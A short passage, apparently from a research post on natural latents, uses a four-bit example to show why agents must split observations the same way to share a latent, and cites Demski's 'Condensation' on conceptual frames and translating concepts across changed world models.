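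The requirement that both agents divide the observation in the same way is less obvious. Suppose an observation consists of four bits. The first and third always match, the second and fourth always match, and the bits are otherwise random. If both agents compare the first half with the second, the natural latent is the two-bit string that appears in each half. If they compare the odd positions with the even ones, the two parts are independent and the natural latent is a constant.

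In *Condensation*, Demski notes that dividing observations into variables imposes a conceptual frame. The given variables need not be directly observable, but the agents must agree that they exist. An agent whose new world model replaces atoms with something unfamiliar may have to translate some of its old concepts before it can find variables that the old and new models share.
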